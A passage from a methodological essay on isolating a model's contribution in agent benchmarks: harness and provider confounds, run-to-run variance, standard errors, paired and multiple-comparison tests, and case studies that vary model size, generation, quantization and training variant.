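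The second objection is that people use complete agents, so a model's separate contribution matters little in practice. Wiedmann and colleagues argue that users decide what to tell an agent, how long to let it run and which model to use. A score from one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to another user's results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this description of deployment, but reply that anyone who publishes a ranking of models still has to isolate the model's contribution.

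Both sides are right, but about different decisions. A customer choosing between two finished products, the small model in A and the large model in B, needs only the 17-point difference between them. A company that already uses B and is considering the larger model needs the 7-point difference between the models in B. A company with the small model in A could gain 10 points by changing only the harness, and might then decide that another 7 are not worth the cost of a larger model. None of these figures is useful to a company with a third harness, unless it has reason to think its harness resembles A or B. To draw conclusions about harnesses more generally, researchers would have to test a representative sample of those people use, much as generalizability theory treats the examiners and questions in a human test as samples from a larger set.

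A low score under one workflow is weak evidence that a model would fail under others. More than half of the failed Phi runs in Wang and Woisetschläger's study ended in a tool error or at the step limit, and some of those models might do better in a harness that suited them. Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled evaluation to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice, but for agents this depends on why they failed.

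### What to fix and what to record

Even under one harness, a comparison works only if everything except the model stays the same. Menzo and colleagues divide the setup of an agent experiment into six factors, which make a useful checklist. They call the material that comes with a task "scaffolding", a word many other papers use for the harness.

| Factor | What it includes | How it could change unnoticed between two models |
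|---|---|---|
| Task | Objective, inputs, correct answer, scoring rules | The judge model is no longer available, and the team replaces it |
| Scaffolding | Task prompt, supplied data and formulas, starting files | One model gets an extra worked example |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning mode, sampling settings, output limit | A model name starts to refer to a newer version |
| Harness | Context management, control flow, built-in operations, stopping | The harness loads different instructions for each model |
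| Tools and skills | Added tools and instructions for the subject, with their versions | An update rewrites a tool's description |
| Provider | The company or local server that runs the model | One provider's safety filter blocks a request that another accepts |

Zhu and colleagues report that a request can succeed through OpenAI's own service but fail through Microsoft's Azure, because Azure applies its own content policy. In the final score, such a failure looks the same as a mistake by the model.

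Controlled decomposition requires dividing the model factor into size, generation, variant, reasoning mode and sampling settings. Only one of the first three should change, and the five factors other than the model should stay the same throughout.

Researchers can't always separate the factors. Menzo and colleagues note that a skill may contain written instructions as well as a tool, so adding a skill can change the scaffolding as well as the tools. A subscription application may set the model version, instructions, context management and basic tools together. Researchers who test models through such applications can compare complete systems, but they can't attribute a difference to the models alone.

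Menzo and colleagues also recommend recording the computing environment, external program versions, resource and cost limits, any intervention by the evaluators, and any technical faults. Each of these should also stay constant unless the researcher is studying it.

Applying the same limit to every model can still favour some of them. In Wang and Woisetschläger's study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coder took more than four times as long per task as the 7-billion one. Under a tight time limit, the larger model would run out of time first, and the measured effect of size would partly reflect its speed on that hardware. A limit on steps would avoid this, but it would favour models that do more in each step.

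## How many runs a comparison needs

Even when everything on that checklist stays the same, running an agent twice usually gives two different scores. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, includes three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness under identical settings. The agent solved 47 of the 107 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times, so the outcome of 33 tasks changed between runs. Anyone comparing two models has to check that the difference in their scores isn't just variation of this kind.

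### Why identical settings give different results

One source of variation is the random choice of tokens at any temperature above zero. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, but its output can still vary between runs because graphics cards round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of cards and on how many requests they process together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

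*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of 12 such hardware and batch settings at temperature zero. In a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Some routines give results that don't depend on the number of requests, but they slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and can still give different results on different types of GPU.

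Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how such a difference can affect the rest of an agent run. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same programming task began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

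### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three open models in two harnesses, at the recommended temperature and at zero, and ran each combination ten times. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

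Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of scores for any of the six pairings of model and harness, and increased it for four. In one harness, it also cut the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Using temperature zero to stabilize scores may therefore weaken the agent without making its scores more stable.

Averaging over several runs is a better remedy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each agent needs as

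n ≥ 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The values of z₁ and z₂ set the risk of error. A common choice allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Then z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84, and the formula becomes roughly n = 16σ²/Δ². With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The second comparison would require 36,000 attempts at tasks.

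### Fifty-two runs of one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in much greater depth. An agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The researchers then measure the program's AUC on a million flights the agent hasn't seen. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program's AUC is 0.7148.

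The main experiment paired each of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs were excluded because the agent's program broke the rules on using data. The ten included the seven highest scores, but excluding all ten barely changed the spread between the pairings' averages.

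The average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095 AUC. The median standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was 0.0107, so repeated runs of one pairing typically varied more than the averages of different pairings did. If a team had run two harnesses three times each with the same model, the weaker one would have scored higher in 28% to 44% of cases. Telling apart the most different harnesses would take about 39 runs of each with one model and 113 with another, according to the formula above.

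The three harnesses also ran 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. Comparing the two models comes close to measuring the effect of size under three fixed workflows. The larger model's average gain was 0.0091, with a 95% interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115. The gain is clearly real, but the smaller model would still win 28% of comparisons based on one run of each. Detecting a gain of this size reliably takes about 21 runs per model.

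| Harness | Gain from the larger model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 0.0110 to 0.0193 |
| Hermes | 0.0067 | 0.0021 to 0.0113 |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 0.0016 to 0.0094 |

The gain in pi was more than twice that in either of the other harnesses. The evidence for this interaction is weaker than the evidence for the average gain, because the researchers had not chosen beforehand which harnesses to compare. They also ran the two models on consecutive days through a hosted service, which could have changed in between.

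They then tested the same programs on flights from the following year. The larger model's average advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and the extra gain in pi was no longer distinguishable from chance. The 52 runs had produced precise estimates for one year's flights, but more runs on those flights could not have shown how well the estimates would hold for another year.

### Variation between tasks

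A benchmark has the same limitation, because its tasks are only a sample of those its designers could have chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

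Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For n tasks with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

(V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n.

V_tasks measures how much the true probability of success varies between tasks, and V_runs is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure.

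A standard deviation over random seeds measures only the variation between runs, because every run uses the same tasks. This is enough when those tasks are the only ones that matter, for example when a company tests an agent on the complete list of jobs it will do. Researchers who want to say which model is better at software repair in general also need to account for how the results vary with the choice of tasks.

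With three seeds, even the variation between runs is hard to estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the observed value. The results for individual tasks give a much better estimate. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

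### Standard errors for scores and differences

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic formulas. If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n].

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. It accounts for both differences between tasks and chance within each attempt, because the results of single attempts at different tasks vary for both reasons.

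For two models tested on different tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A fixed tool workflow gives both models the same tasks, so researchers can subtract the scores task by task. If d_i is model B's score on task i minus model A's, and d̄ is the average of these differences, the paired standard error is

SE_paired = √{Σ(d_i − d̄)² / [n(n − 1)]}.

Pairing helps when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out. In harness B above, the small model solved 50 of 100 tasks and the large one 57, and the margin of error on that 7-point size effect depends on how many tasks both solved. Suppose both models solve 49 tasks, the small model alone solves 1 and the large model alone solves 8. The paired 95% margin is then about ±6 points, and the large model's lead is distinguishable from zero. If both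 solve only 35 tasks, the small model alone solves 15 and the large model alone solves 22, the margin is about ±12 points and the lead could be chance.

When a publication gives only total scores from single runs, Wang's rule of thumb is to take the standard error of one model's score as roughly the paired standard error of the difference. Pairing helps more when runs are repeated and averaged, because once it cancels out the shared difficulty of the tasks, much of the remaining noise comes from the runs. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing alone, and between 2 and 4 with both.

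### What sixty tasks can resolve

The standard deviations that Wang and Woisetschläger reported over their three seeds leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The calculations below are not theirs, but use their published scores. For the best score, 33.9%, on the stated 60 tasks, the formula gives

√(0.339 × 0.661 / 60) = 0.061,

so the 95% interval is 33.9% ± 12 points, or about 22% to 46%.

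This figure is cautious because it treats the average of three runs as a single run. Treating all 180 attempts as independent would give ±7 points, which is too narrow unless every task is equally hard. The true margin is between the two, probably nearer to ±12, because cost tasks were far easier than reliability tasks. Treating the mix of 25 cost tasks and 35 reliability tasks as fixed also narrows the interval, to roughly ±10 points.

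The next table shows the differences between models alongside margins calculated with the same cautious approach. The paired margins use Wang's rule of thumb, so the actual results for each task could make them wider or narrower.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin, unpaired | 95% margin, paired (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 7B and 32B | 0 points | ±17 | ±12 |
| Best Qwen coder and Phi4 Mini | 5.3 points | ±17 | ±12 |
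| Best Qwen coder and Qwen 3B | 5.6 points | ±17 | ±12 |
| Best Qwen coder and best Mistral model | 8.9 points | ±16 | ±12 |
| Phi4 Mini and Phi 3.5 | about 28.6 points | ±11 | ±11 |

Among the model comparisons, only the generation effect in the Phi family is clear. The order of the best models from the three families is still uncertain, as is the coder model's slight disadvantage at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the coder advantage would need to be around 12 points or more to be clear by this measure. The gap between the two kinds of task is also clear, at 44 points for the average Qwen model.

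The 7-billion and 32-billion coders have identical scores, but the scores alone can't rule out a size effect. If the models solved the same tasks, the evidence for similar performance would be fairly strong. But if they solved different ones, the larger model could be several points better or worse on new tasks.

More seeds would have helped only up to a point. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired comparison can detect with 80% probability:

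δ = 2.8 × √[(V_diff + V_A / K + V_B / K) / n].

V_diff is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two models' true success probabilities, and V_A and V_B are the variances of single attempts. In an example, Miller assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models. V_A and V_B are then each 1/6 and V_diff is 1/12, although Miller's paper gives 1/9 for V_diff. Using 1/12, the smallest detectable difference with 60 tasks is 23 points with one run of each model, 16 with three and 10 with unlimited runs. With 500 tasks and unlimited runs, it is still 3.6 points. The nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for a 2-point difference would therefore show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not necessarily on new ones. The limits would be lower for closely related models, because their results agree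 more.

Scores near zero need a different formula for their confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals based on the normal distribution are usually too narrow on small benchmarks. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If a model solves 3 of the 35 reliability tasks, the usual formula gives an interval from about −1% to 18%, although a score can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 3% to 22%. If a model solves none, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, and the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 10%. The reliability scores in the edge study are therefore too uncertain to rank its better models.

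### Planning and analysing a comparison

A researcher should first decide how large a difference between agents must be to change a decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) shows that this threshold affects how much of a benchmark is worth running. Huang replayed completed benchmarks to find what share of the tasks reliably gave the same verdict on two agents as the full run. When any lead counted, the share was 15% in AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, but 90% in SWE-bench Verified. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough under the main rules, but requiring a lead of at least 5 points reduced the number of tasks needed.

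Both models should then attempt every task the same number of times, and the researcher should keep every result. The analysis can estimate the uncertainty of a difference by resampling whole tasks. For the edge study, this would mean drawing 25 cost tasks and 35 reliability tasks at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and keeping all runs of both models for each task drawn. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated differences form the interval. Drawing individual attempts instead would repeat the mistake of treating 180 attempts as 180 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks, so an interval that barely excludes zero deserves caution.

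García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, grouped attempts by task in their comparisons on a benchmark of 15 tasks, each repeated five times. Their 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 58 of 75 attempts (77.3%) and their 9-billion-parameter model in 60 (80.0%), but those attempts cover only 15 different tasks. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of analysis, including pairing by question and grouping repeated runs.

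Showing that two models perform equally well requires a separate test. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, for example 5 points, and calls the models equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that combines such margins with paired comparisons and resampling of whole questions. The claim that a 7-billion-parameter coder matches a 32-billion one would need a test like this.

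Testing many differences also produces false discoveries. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all the models were equal, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. The Holm correction reduces this risk by starting with the smallest p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal. With 45 tests, that p-value must be below 0.05/45, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied this correction to their three pairs of harnesses, and the larger gain in pi remained significant against both others on the original year's flights. If a researcher names three comparisons before seeing any results, one each for size, generation and variant, the smallest p-value only has to be below about 0.017. That threshold doesn't apply to the three most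 striking differences chosen afterwards, because choosing them requires looking at all 45.

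## Experiments that change one property of the model

Published studies rarely plan comparisons of size, generation and variant this carefully, but several from 2026 change one of the three while keeping the tool workflow fixed. Most give no intervals for the differences they report. Any margin below that does not come from the study itself is a rough calculation from the published scores, using the formulas in the previous section.

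### Size

The best-controlled size comparison is in the data-engineering benchmark of García-Carrasco and colleagues. Every model attempted each of the 15 tasks five times. The tasks come from the team's own work on city transport. In one, the agent cleans a public-transport timetable. It has to delete stops with impossible coordinates but keep a stop time of 25:10, because timetables use such times for services that run past midnight.

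The agent can read, write and edit files, run commands and submit its work. It makes at most one call per turn, has no network access, and must stop after 150 calls or 90 minutes. A program scores the submitted files by fixed rules, without a judge model. The Qwen 3.5 models all ran on the same graphics card with the same decoding settings, and their parameters were stored in about 4 bits each.

| Qwen 3.5 model | Success rate | 95% interval | Tasks solved all five times | Median time |
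|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10.7% | 0 to 24% | 0 | 39.6 s |
| 4B | 77.3% | 57 to 93% | 10 | 30.3 s |
| 9B | 80.0% | 63 to 93% | 9 | 42.9 s |
| 27B | 98.7% | 96 to 100% | 14 | 79.0 s |
| 35B-A3B | 93.3% | 85 to 100% | 12 | 23.3 s |

Among the first four models, which are dense, success rises unevenly with size. It jumps between 2 and 4 billion parameters and rises again between 9 and 27 billion. From 4 to 9 billion, it rises by only 2.7 points, and the number of tasks solved on all five attempts falls by one.

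The jump at the bottom is partly a matter of tool use. The 2-billion model failed 67 times, and 31 of those runs ended in malformed tool calls or in a loop of repeated calls. No larger Qwen model at 4 bits failed in either way. But even if all 31 runs had succeeded, the 2-billion model would have reached only 52%, which is still 25 points below the 4-billion one. The rest of the gap lies in the work itself, at least under this workflow. (Without any tools, the same step in size is worth only 8 points.)

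Most of the benchmark's tasks are too easy to separate the largest models. The six Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, including newer releases, solved 11 of the 15 tasks in at least 29 of 30 attempts, so only the other four tasks could separate them. The hardest task requires the agent to produce a database query that it cannot run offline, and these models solved it in 14 of 30 attempts. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that their study separates tiers of capability but does not rank the largest models, which seems right.

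*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second size comparison, with scores further from both ends of the scale. It tested agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct used the same eight tools, the same temperature and the same limit of fifteen rounds of tool calls. Over ten benchmarks with 2,917 questions, the average score over three runs was 26.6% for the 8B model and 31.3% for the 32B model. The difference is 4.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±2 points, so the larger model is better overall. However, its lead on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 points, so the size effect on any one benchmark would have been a poor guide to the effect on the others.

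### Precision and mixture-of-experts models

For an operator with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, a model's memory use matters more than its parameter count. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 gigabytes for its parameters alone. Quantization, which rounds each parameter to about 4 bits, makes the model fit. If researchers quantize only the models that would not fit otherwise, precision changes together with size, and the larger models' scores include any damage from rounding.

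García-Carrasco and colleagues avoided this by quantizing every model in the main comparison. They then ran the three smallest at 16-bit precision to check whether quantization had reduced their performance.

| Size | 4-bit | 16-bit | Change from 4-bit to 16-bit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10.7% | 9.3% | −1.3 | −10.7 to 8.0 |
| 4B | 77.3% | 69.3% | −8.0 | −17.3 to 1.3 |
| 9B | 80.0% | 81.3% | +1.3 | −8.0 to 10.7 |

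This control isolates the effect of quantization unusually well, because both versions of a model come from the same training and differ only in rounding. None of the three differences is distinguishable from zero, but quantization could still be harmful, since the interval at 9 billion parameters allows a loss of almost 11 points. The team could not test the 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits because it would not fit on the card.

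The control also shows that measurements of a small size effect can be unreliable. At 4 billion parameters, the 4-bit version leads by 8 points, but this is probably mostly noise, since there is no obvious reason why rounding should improve a model. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters adds 2.7 points at 4 bits and 12 points at 16 bits, so the estimated size effect depends heavily on which series is run. By contrast, going from 2 to 4 billion parameters adds at least 60 points in both series.

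For an operator short of memory, precision can reverse which of two models counts as smaller. The 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 6.5 gigabytes, while the 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs about 8. The 9-billion-parameter model also scored 11 points higher.

Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to order by size. For Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, neither the active nor the total parameter count alone predicts both score and speed. Its active parameter count puts it between the 2-billion and 4-billion dense models, but it scored higher than the 9-billion one. It has the most total parameters in the series, but scored 5 points below the 27-billion model, a difference that could be due to chance. It was also the fastest of the five, taking less than a third of the 27-billion model's time.

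Even this comparison changes the quantization format as well as the architecture, because the 35B-A3B model ran in a more compact 4-bit format than the dense models to leave memory for a long context. The cleanest estimate of the effect of size therefore uses only dense models at one precision.

### Generation

The same data-engineering study includes three generations at one size. The 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 scored 98.7%, 96.0% and 93.3%. The intervals overlap, so these scores do not establish a decline. All three models also scored so close to the maximum that a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

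Efficiency did change, with Qwen 3.6 using about a third fewer tokens than Qwen 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 making a median of 8 tool calls, compared with 13 to 15 for the older two. But Qwen 3.8 ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.6, following the developer's recommendations, although García-Carrasco and colleagues describe the decoding settings as fixed. Qwen 3.8 also ran below its default reasoning effort and in a slightly different 4-bit format. These differences may explain some of the reduction in tool calls.

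A harder benchmark can show a larger difference between generations. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared three releases of Google's Gemini Flash in the Hermes-Agent harness. All three had the same harness configuration, tools, tasks, task order and rules for what the agent remembers between tasks. Each of the 120 tasks has five levels, which are successive assignments in one professional role, such as maintaining a processor design. An agent that fails a level cannot attempt the later ones, which also count as failed. In one trial, the agent had a single submission per level. In the other, it received feedback after a failed submission and could try once more.

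| Release | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback | Tokens used, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.0% | 23.5% | 389 million |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 486 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.2% | 30.7% | 796 million |

Gemini 3.7, the middle release, did best in both trials. Zhao and colleagues conclude that performance does not improve consistently from one release to the next. They give no intervals, but based on the share of tasks that reached each level, the margin on a paired difference is roughly ±5 points with one submission and ±6 with feedback. Gemini 3.7 led Gemini 3.8 by 4.2 points in the first trial and 3.0 in the second, so its lead could easily be chance. The clearest result is the 10-point gain from Gemini 3.6 to 3.7 with feedback.

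Even those margins are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 120 tasks were independent. The agent carries its notes from each task into the next, so a useful or misleading note early in the run can affect many later tasks. Each trial was a single run, so the researchers would have to repeat the whole sequence several times to find out how much this matters.

Zhao and colleagues used the same harness configuration for all three releases but left reasoning effort at each model's default, which may have differed between releases. In the first trial, Gemini 3.8 used 64% more tokens than Gemini 3.7 and passed fewer levels. It may reason for longer by default, or it may have taken less direct routes through the tasks, and the token totals don't show which. Model size may also have changed along with generation, because "Flash" is a product tier and successive Flash models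 don't necessarily have the same number of parameters.

The same doubt applies to a much larger gain in robot control. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built one harness that lets language models operate robot arms, and tested it on 42 simulated tasks, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The models received camera images, camera positions and the robot's state, but no depth measurements and no signal that they had succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19.17% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 37.50%, averaged over five task categories.

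These two models each attempted every task once. The unpaired margin on the 18-point gain is about ±19 points, and the paired margin is probably closer to ±14. An improvement is therefore likely, but it could be anywhere from a few points to more than thirty.

The sizes of the Qwen models in this study are public, so two generations can be compared at nearly the same total size. Qwen3.5-122B completed no tasks, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, completed 25.0% over six attempts at each task. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 8.06%, but six older Qwen models, some of them far larger, scored zero. Yuan and colleagues infer that what a model was trained on matters more for robot use than how large it is.

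The results support part of this explanation, since something other than total size separates the two generations. But a new generation changes the architecture and post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools) as well as the training data. Yuan and colleagues did not vary the training data on its own, so their explanation remains a conjecture. Size also mattered within the newest generation, where the 125-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as the 27-billion-parameter one.

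Their analysis of errors is more informative about what improved. The older Qwen Flash and Plus models made errors such as reversed coordinate transformations in 47% to 82% of their geometric calculations, compared with 8.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The older models also misread the scene in 12% to 24% of trials, for instance by mistaking an upside-down cup for an upright one, and the newer model never did. GPT-5.6 Sol already made almost no errors of either kind, so the GPT models must have improved in other ways. The remaining candidates include locating the same point in two camera views, where even GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 31.5% of attempts.

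### Tasks that a newer model has already seen

Controlled decomposition requires fixed tasks, but this complicates comparisons between generations. Once a benchmark is public, its tasks can enter the training data of any later model, along with solutions and transcripts of earlier agents. A newer model may then score higher than one trained before publication because its training data included the tasks, and controlling prompts, tools or runtime would not remove that advantage.

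Developers seldom disclose enough to check this, but Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) do in *Trajectory2Gym*. They trained five Qwen3 models further on examples of tool use and tested each model before and after on several benchmarks. In one of these, Tau1, the agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They state that the airline part is a seen-task setting, meaning that the training covered tasks that also appear in the test.

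| Qwen3 model | Gain on airline tasks (seen) | Gain on shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24 | 28 |
| 4B | 20 | 20 |
| 8B | 30 | 17 |
| 14B | 32 | 20 |
| 30B-A3B | 30 | 15 |

For the three largest models, the gain on the airline tasks was 12 to 15 points greater than on the shop tasks, as would be expected if larger models remember more of what they have seen. But the evidence is weak, because the airline part has only 50 tasks, each model attempted them once, and the two domains differ in other ways, including how much room for improvement each one left. Hu and colleagues also report large gains on benchmarks that they do not mark as seen, so exposure can't fully explain the improvement.

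Even a model that has never seen the test tasks or memorised their answers may have practised with the same tools, company policies or style of customer. Whether this milder exposure counts as contamination depends on the question. The practice is a real benefit to a shop that uses those tools, but it confounds any claim about general skill with tools.

The same doubt applies to the Gemini and GPT results, though to different degrees. A robot task requires a sequence of movements that fit the positions of particular objects, so a memorised solution would probably help less than on a quiz. *Continual Learning Exam* hides its reference answers from the agent during a run, but Zhao and colleagues have published the dataset and proposed using it to train models. Later Gemini releases may well have trained on it. If so, a fourth row added to the paper's table next year would not be comparable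 with the first three.

A researcher can test for contamination by adding tasks written after the newer model's training ended. If the generation effect is 15 points on the public tasks and 3 on new ones of similar difficulty, exposure to the public tasks during training is a likely reason for the difference. Reusing old tasks with changed names, numbers and files takes less work, but it only detects memorised details and would miss a memorised method.

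### Variants that share a starting point

Comparing a model with its own further-trained version comes closer to isolating a single cause than other comparisons of variants, because the two share the same architecture, parameter count and original training. Hu and colleagues also kept the tasks, tool interface, decoding, simulated user and scorer the same before and after their training. The next table shows the results on Tau2, a newer customer-service benchmark, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where many tasks need only one correct tool call.

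| Qwen3 model | Tau2, before | Tau2, after | Function calling, before | Function calling, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 23.3% | 37.5% | 55.9% | 66.5% |
| 4B | 19.2% | 69.2% | 62.9% | 74.9% |
| 8B | 25.0% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| 14B | 25.0% | 80.8% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| 30B-A3B | 28.3% | 84.2% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

The gains on Tau2 are far too large to be due to chance, even though each model attempted each of the roughly 100 tasks only once. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 49 points, with an unpaired margin of error of about ±12. The further-trained 4-billion model also beat the original 30-billion model by 41 points, so differences between variants can outweigh differences in size on this benchmark.

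The effects of size and agent training also interact, but the direction depends on the benchmark. On Tau2, larger models benefited more from the training. The largest model was only 5 points ahead of the smallest before it and 47 points ahead afterwards. This resembles the edge study, in which coder training helped only above a certain size. On the function-calling benchmark, larger models benefited less. The gain was around 11 points for the smaller models and 3 for the largest, which had started much higher.

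Part of this interaction may come from the training data. Hu and colleagues gave larger models more examples, from about 11,600 for the smallest to 19,900 for the largest. The steeper rise with size on Tau2 therefore mixes the effects of size and additional data. Separating them would require training every size of model on the same examples.

The training also made four of the five models worse on one category of the function-calling benchmark, simple requests from real users. Their scores there fell by 6 to 13 points, a drop that the averages don't show. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to gather information first, when the task required a single immediate call.

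Comparing the model before and after training shows that the training worked as a whole, but not which parts of it helped. Hu and colleagues therefore also changed single parts of the 8-billion-parameter model's training. The most tightly controlled of these experiments changed how much each customer conversation counts. One conversation can yield several training examples, so long conversations dominate if every example counts equally. For example, if one conversation yields three examples and another yields one, the first gets 75% of the weight. The researchers instead gave each conversation the same total weight, so each of these two would get 50%.

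Both versions were trained on the same conversations and examples, and learned to imitate the same parts of them. Equal weights raised the Tau2 score from 52.5% to 74.2%, while scores on the other two benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. This comparison comes closer to isolating a single cause than any other variant comparison in this section. However, each version was trained only once. Training is partly random, and repeating the test on the finished models would not show how much that randomness affected the scores.

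### Variants that differ in more than one way

The second-best isolation of a single property comes from a comparison of two ways of generating text. Nearly all current language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another and cannot revise earlier tokens. A diffusion language model starts from a corrupted block of text and corrects it over several passes, so it can still revise the beginning of a tool call after drafting the end. *DLLM Agent* (Zhen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one model of each kind in the same research workflow, in which a planner divides a question among searching and writing agents. Both models had the same tools, prompts, interaction limits and training budget, and were trained on the same recorded runs.

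At similar accuracy, the diffusion agents finished more than 30% faster on average than the autoregressive agents, with fewer rounds and tool calls. The diffusion agents did better on questions where several conditions have to hold at once, while the autoregressive agents did better on chains where each answer leads to the next question. The diffusion agents were also more likely to produce invalid tool calls, so a strict parser would lower their scores more than a lenient one would.

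Zhen and colleagues describe the generation mechanism as the only thing that varies. Their own account of the training shows that this is not quite so. The autoregressive model learned to predict the next token. The diffusion model learned from a weighted sum,

loss = (error in restoring corrupted text) + 0.5 × (error in predicting the next token).

The two models therefore saw the same data but learned from it differently. This may be unavoidable, since a model has to learn to restore text before it can generate that way. The experiment compares two complete approaches, including their training, so it does not show that the order in which tokens appear caused the difference.

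Among successful runs, the diffusion agents backtracked less and corrected fewer conflicts. But the two kinds of agent may have succeeded on different questions. If the diffusion agents mostly solved easier ones, that alone could explain the difference. Comparing only the questions that both kinds solved would remove most of this problem.

Comparisons between instruction-following and "thinking" versions of a model are the least able to isolate the effect of one property. A thinking model spends much more computation on each answer, because it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, and it has usually gone through different post-training as well. The Qwen coder pairs in the edge study also differ in training, which their developer chose, but they don't necessarily differ as much in computation.

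Sun and colleagues tested the thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, but compared their accuracy only without tools. The thinking version averaged 19.7% over the ten benchmarks and the Instruct version 17.0%. The thinking version scored 13 points higher on one set of web-research questions but 5 points lower on a set about recent news images. In the full agent workflow, it took more than five times as long per question, and the team continued with the Instruct version alone, so their main results don't include the thinking version's accuracy as an agent. Its small lead without tools is a poor guide to that accuracy, because an agent can look up much of what a model would otherwise have to work out.

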